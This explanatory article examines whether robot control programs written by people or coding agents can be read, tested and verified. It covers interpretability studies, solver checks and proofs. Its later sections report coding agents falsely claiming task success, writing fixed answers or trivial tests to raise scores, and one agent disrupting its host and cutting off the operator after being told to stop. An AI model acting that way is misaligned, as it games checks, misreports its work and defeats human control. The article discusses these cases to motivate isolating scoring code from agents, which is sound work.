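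Coding agents could help produce the missing data. Tsui and colleagues suggest using their agent's successful simulated runs to train VLAs. Shi and colleagues tried something similar on a physical robot, using a system called Tether to adapt ten recordings of MAESTRO at work to new arrangements of objects. Tether succeeded in taking a bowl from a shelf 95% of the time with these recordings and 100% with human demonstrations.

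One argument for keeping planning separate is that a planner can recover from failed steps. In MAESTRO's logs, 47 of 63 steps that failed at first were later marked as successful. However, the agent made these judgements itself, and it can't recover from a failure it misses. When people checked 55 claims that a whole task was complete, 22 were false.

Code also has an advantage on rare tasks, for which there may be nobody willing to collect demonstrations. In Wu and colleagues' tests with the WidowX arm, a program that used the general-purpose X-VLA scored 87.5% on new scenes, compared with 70.8% for a version of X-VLA trained for that benchmark. On new tasks, the program scored 66.7% and the trained version 87.5%. Practice with code can replace demonstrations in some cases, but it doesn't always generalise better.

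## Can people read, test and verify these programs?

Even when a program works no better than a neural policy, people may prefer it because they can check it. Checking can mean following the code, predicting from it what the robot will do, tracing a failure to a particular line, or proving before deployment that the program stays within some limit.

Suppose a robot has to put a glass in a drawer. Its program includes this function, which sets the gripper's speed based on the estimated distance to the glass in metres:

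```python
def approach_speed(distance):
    if distance < 0.05:
        return 0.02      # metres per second
    if distance < 0.20:
        return 0.10
    return 0.25
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can follow this function and predict its output. If the gripper hits the glass too fast, a log can show what distance the function received and which line ran. It's also easy to prove that the function never returns a speed above 0.25 metres per second.

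But the distance comes from a neural network that looks for the glass in a camera image. If the glass is 4 centimetres away and the network's estimate is 40 centimetres, the function returns 0.25 and the robot knocks the glass over. Nobody can find this mistake by reading the function, because every line is correct. An engineer can see from the log that the estimate was wrong, but can't tell why from the network's weights.

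Other kinds of written code are harder to check:

| | Follow the code | Predict the behaviour | Trace a failure | Prove a limit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short controller | Yes | Yes, if its inputs are correct | Yes, except inside neural networks | Often |
| Large program from a search | One part at a time | Only roughly | Often, with good logs | For small parts |
| Reward function | Yes | No | Sometimes, to a reward term | For the score, but not the movement |
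| Code written during the task | Only once it exists | Not before the task | Often, from the logs | Only through automatic checks and built-in limits |

A person could read any one function in RHO's 2,016-line program for LIBERO, but to predict the robot's behaviour they would have to work out how all the detectors, thresholds and retries affect each other. Tracing failures was more practical, and this is how the faulty lift check was found. Elmaaroufi and colleagues call the program neurosymbolic because its readable code depends on neural networks for perception and grasping. A person therefore can't tell from the code why the grasp network proposed a particular grasp.

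Reading a reward function can reveal a mistake in the formula, such as the one in Eureka's spinning penalty, but not how the trained robot will move.

A runtime agent's code doesn't exist until the task is under way, so people can't review it in advance, but they can review the functions the agent will be allowed to call. In CodeActionBench, for example, the movement functions reject a command if the planner can't find a path, and stop the arm if it stays stuck. After the task, people can study the logs, as Lyu and colleagues did.

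### Do readers understand the code?

Researchers have often assumed that people can understand programs, without testing whether they do. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the car-racing programs, describes them as "human-readable by construction" and says that experiments can't easily demonstrate interpretability. Elmaaroufi and colleagues call RHO's programs interpretable in their abstract, but their main experiments measure success, cost and speed, not whether people understand the code.

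*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) said that nobody had systematically tested the claim that programmatic policies are interpretable. The study used GPT-4 as a substitute for human readers. One copy of GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in everyday language, without going line by line. A second copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. A third is given only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. If the rebuilt program behaves like the original, the explanation must have captured the important parts of the program.

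The test used programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources, build units and fight. The researchers compared the actions of the original and rebuilt programs in the same situations. They then made the originals harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on the game.

| Actions that matched | Original program | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
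| 20 programs found by a search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 programs written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The high scores in the first column should be compared with a baseline, because many programs for this game behave alike. A different program picked at random from the 20 matched 73.3% of the original's actions, so with only 23 useless lines added, GPT-4's explanations were no better than a random guess on this measure. This matters for programs from a long search, which can accumulate code that no longer does anything useful.

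The result also depends on taking the best of five rebuilt programs each time. GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a human reader, or less about an unusual programming language. Bashir and colleagues still consider studies with people the gold standard.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then converts the tree into Python `if` and `else` statements. In a user study, 19 machine learning practitioners looked at policies for the video game Pong from INTERPRETER and three other methods. They rated how easily they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it chose its actions for the right reasons. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings on all three.

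These ratings are opinions, and people can feel that they understand a program without being able to predict what it does. A stronger test would show participants new situations in the game and ask them to predict what the policy will do. The participants were also experts reading a policy for a simple game, so their ratings may not apply to a factory technician reading 2,000 lines of robot code.

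A reader can follow every line of a program and still miss its main idea. In a simulated farming task, INTERPRETER produced a program that exactly reproduced an expert's schedule of three fertiliser doses, applied 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program's first line checks whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days since sowing is below −17.5. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on sensible inputs, but someone reading its comparisons could easily miss that they produce a simple schedule.

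Kohler and colleagues have better evidence that people can correct such programs. Their Pong program sometimes used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. This worked because the two were 99.9% correlated in training, but it can fail if the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. Replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` prevented the drop in performance without retraining. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the program left rescued divers underwater because the reward didn't count them. After the researchers added one line to make the submarine surface when it had a diver on board, the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

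Earlier research had identified both faults, so these examples show that people can fix a known problem, but not that they would find it by reading the program. The programs received object positions from the game's memory. If the positions came from a camera, a reader would also have to consider whether an error came from the program's logic or from a failure to track the ball.

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers use simpler measures of how easy a program is to understand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the time and memory that a policy needs to choose an action. These measures are repeatable, but they miss much of what makes code readable. For example, renaming `distance` to `x7` would make a program harder to understand without making it slower.

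Program length is a clearer obstacle. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of four because people find large ones hard to understand, even though deeper programs can represent better policies. RHO's search put no comparable limit on its code. Elmaaroufi and colleagues suggest adding program size as a second goal, which would at least show the trade-off between size and performance.

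### Checks before the robot moves

Software can check some properties automatically. The glass-and-drawer task shows what different checks can catch.

The simplest check tests whether the parts of a program fit together. GaP's type check, for example, would reject a program that passed the outline of the glass to a step that needs a position in space. The check guarantees that the declared connections fit, but not that the data is correct. A position measured from the camera may have the same type as one measured from the robot's base, and confusing them would send the gripper to the wrong place.

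Chen and colleagues found that some of their agents' first drafts had faulty connections that would have crashed the program. When a single agent wrote the entire graph, every attempt failed the check, though a stronger model might have done better. A physical robot running graphs with valid connections still failed to insert some USB-C plugs because shadows hid the port or the depth estimate was wrong.

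A behaviour tree organises the robot's conditions and actions into branches. To put the glass away, one branch might check whether the drawer is open. If it isn't, the robot tries to open it, and if that fails, it puts the glass down and stops. People can see the order of the steps and the response to each failure without reading the code inside each step. Software can also confirm that every path includes a check of the drawer before the robot lets go of the glass. This guarantees that the check comes first, but the check may depend on a vision model that mistakes a closed drawer for an open one.

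Imposing a structure may also reduce performance. Elmaaroufi and colleagues used RHO to search for programs in different forms. With the open model Qwen3.6, free-form programs succeeded in 35.0% of trials. Finite state machines, another structured format in which the robot moves between named stages, succeeded in 18.1%. But the agent tested its programs only five times in the state-machine search, compared with 61 times in the free-form search, so the structure may not explain the whole gap. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, behaviour trees succeeded in 33.9% of trials, but the researchers didn't report a free-form search with that model.

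### Checking a plan with logic

*Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a program makes logical sense before the robot runs it. People first describe what each skill requires and changes. Opening a drawer, for instance, requires an empty gripper and an unlocked drawer. A language model then writes a specification of what the instruction requires and a program to carry it out.

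Suppose the program picks up the glass, opens the drawer and puts the glass inside. An SMT solver, software that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks the program against the specification. The gripper needs to be empty to open the drawer, but it is holding the glass, so the solver reports a conflict. The language model then moves the drawer step to the beginning.

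The corrected program may still rely on something the robot doesn't know, such as whether the drawer is locked. The system therefore gives every step a score,

confidence = C × L.

C is a language model's estimate of how plausible the step is. L is 1 if a planner can confirm from the known facts that the step is possible, and 0 if it can't. If C is 0.8 but the known facts don't include the state of the lock, L is 0 and so is the confidence. The system then writes a short program to check the drawer and uses the result to revise that step.

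In simulation, the researchers compared the full system with Code as Policies and with a version of it that added only a solver check. These are averages across their four kinds of task:

| Success rate | Some facts missing | All relevant facts available |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 23.3% | 72.5% |
| Code as Policies with a solver check | 25.4% | 78.8% |
| Full system | 62.9% | 86.3% |

When facts were missing, the solver check alone barely helped, because a program can be consistent with wrong information about the room. Most of the improvement came from having the robot look for the missing facts.

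When some facts were missing, the success rate on a physical arm rose from 10.6% with Code as Policies to 57.5% with the full system. Irreversible actions, from which the robot couldn't recover, fell from 53 to 7. Because some still occurred, the results don't support the paper's statement that the method ensures "only safe and grounded code is deployed". Even with all the facts, the system succeeded only 20% of the time in tasks that involved turning on a light, mainly because the robot couldn't press the switch accurately.

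The logical check guarantees only that the program agrees with the specification, given the facts and skill descriptions. It assumes that perception has already turned the scene into true statements, such as "the drawer is closed". The specification can also be wrong, and because the same language model writes it and the program, both may contain the same mistake. If a person says "the glass" and means the wine glass, the model may write both for the water glass, and the solver will then find no conflict. Fu and colleagues note in *Code as Agent Harness* that human intent, like perception, is not code.

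### What a proof covers

No procedure can verify every program, but small programs without loops are much easier to verify because they have a limited number of branches, and software can check each one. This is part of the appeal of VIPER, a 2018 method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A proof about the tree doesn't cover the network, so the robot has to run the tree.

The speed function at the start of this section is a small decision tree. Suppose people want to prove that the gripper never gets a command above 0.10 metres per second when it is within 10 centimetres of the glass. Only the last branch returns a higher speed, and it runs only if the estimated distance is at least 20 centimetres. If the estimate is exact, that branch can't run within 10 centimetres of the glass, which completes the proof.

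With a real camera, the estimate could be too high by some error e. At a true distance of 10 centimetres or less, the estimate is then at most 0.10 + e, and the slow branches are certain to run if

0.10 + e < 0.20.

The guarantee therefore holds if the estimate is never more than 10 centimetres too high. People can't confirm this from the code, so they have to test the vision model, and a test in one room may not predict its errors in another. If the model sometimes misses the glass completely, the error may have no useful limit.

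A program that software can verify may still be too large for people to understand. Kohler and colleagues note that VIPER can produce decision trees with very many branches. A person can always find the rules that led to one action, but could not work through the whole tree by hand. The paper also cites a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues that some questions about why a model made a decision can be answered quickly for decision trees, while researchers do not expect a fast general method for neural networks with several layers. Trees therefore have an advantage for automatic checking, even when they are hard to read.

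### Why the agent's own report isn't enough

A coding agent usually tells people whether it has finished the task. In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues compared these reports with the verdicts of the hidden checking program. They published the results for the three most successful combinations of model and harness:

| Failed attempts | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, shared harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
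|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Agent claimed success | 3 (15%) | 13 (34%) | 11 (27%) |
| Agent reported failure | 14 (70%) | 14 (37%) | 12 (29%) |
| Agent made no claim | 3 (15%) | 11 (29%) | 18 (44%) |

In some attempts, the agents reached the limit on function calls or movement time before giving a verdict. When Opus did give a verdict on a failed attempt, it was wrong almost half the time with either harness. Astra was wrong in 3 of 17 such attempts.

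When Astra said it had finished a task, the claim was false in 3 of 57 cases, or about 5%. About 27% of such claims by Opus were false with either harness. These rates depend partly on how often the agents succeed, so they would probably be higher on harder tasks. The agents rarely made the opposite mistake, reporting only two successful attempts as failures across all three combinations.

The agents' false claims may have been mistakes rather than attempts to deceive. The agents had to judge the result from ordinary camera images and the robot's feedback, and an arm can complete every movement but still leave the object in the wrong place. An agent that misjudges where a mug is may also make the same mistake when it checks its work. A separate sensor, a different model or a person is less likely to repeat it.

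### Keeping the agent away from the test

A bad check does more damage during a program search because the search builds on whatever scores well. An agent can raise its score by writing a better program, but also by finding the answers or changing how the test works. If the check doesn't detect these shortcuts, the search may keep a program that doesn't do the task.

This problem arose in both RHO and GaP. Chen and colleagues report that coding agents sometimes invent skills that don't exist or set success tests that are trivial to pass. GaP therefore has separate parts for writing graphs and testing them, which reduces the incentive to make the tests easier.

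In early runs of RHO, agents wrote fixed answers for individual trials instead of general programs. Elmaaroufi and colleagues told one agent to stop, but it disrupted the computer it was running on and cut off the operator's connection. They concluded that written instructions were not enough to contain an agent trying to raise a score.

The final version of RHO keeps the scoring code, the lists of test cases and the prompts for any AI judge out of the agent's workspace. The agent can still practise in the simulator, but only through approved functions. An automatic check also rejects any new program that comes with changes to the protected scoring files.

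These barriers protect the score, but they don't ensure that the test is a good one. RHO's agents still wrote their special cases for particular grocery items. People reading the code can look for these, along with fixed coordinates or references to particular trials. That would be much harder with a network's weights, though it could still take a long time in a 2,000-line program.
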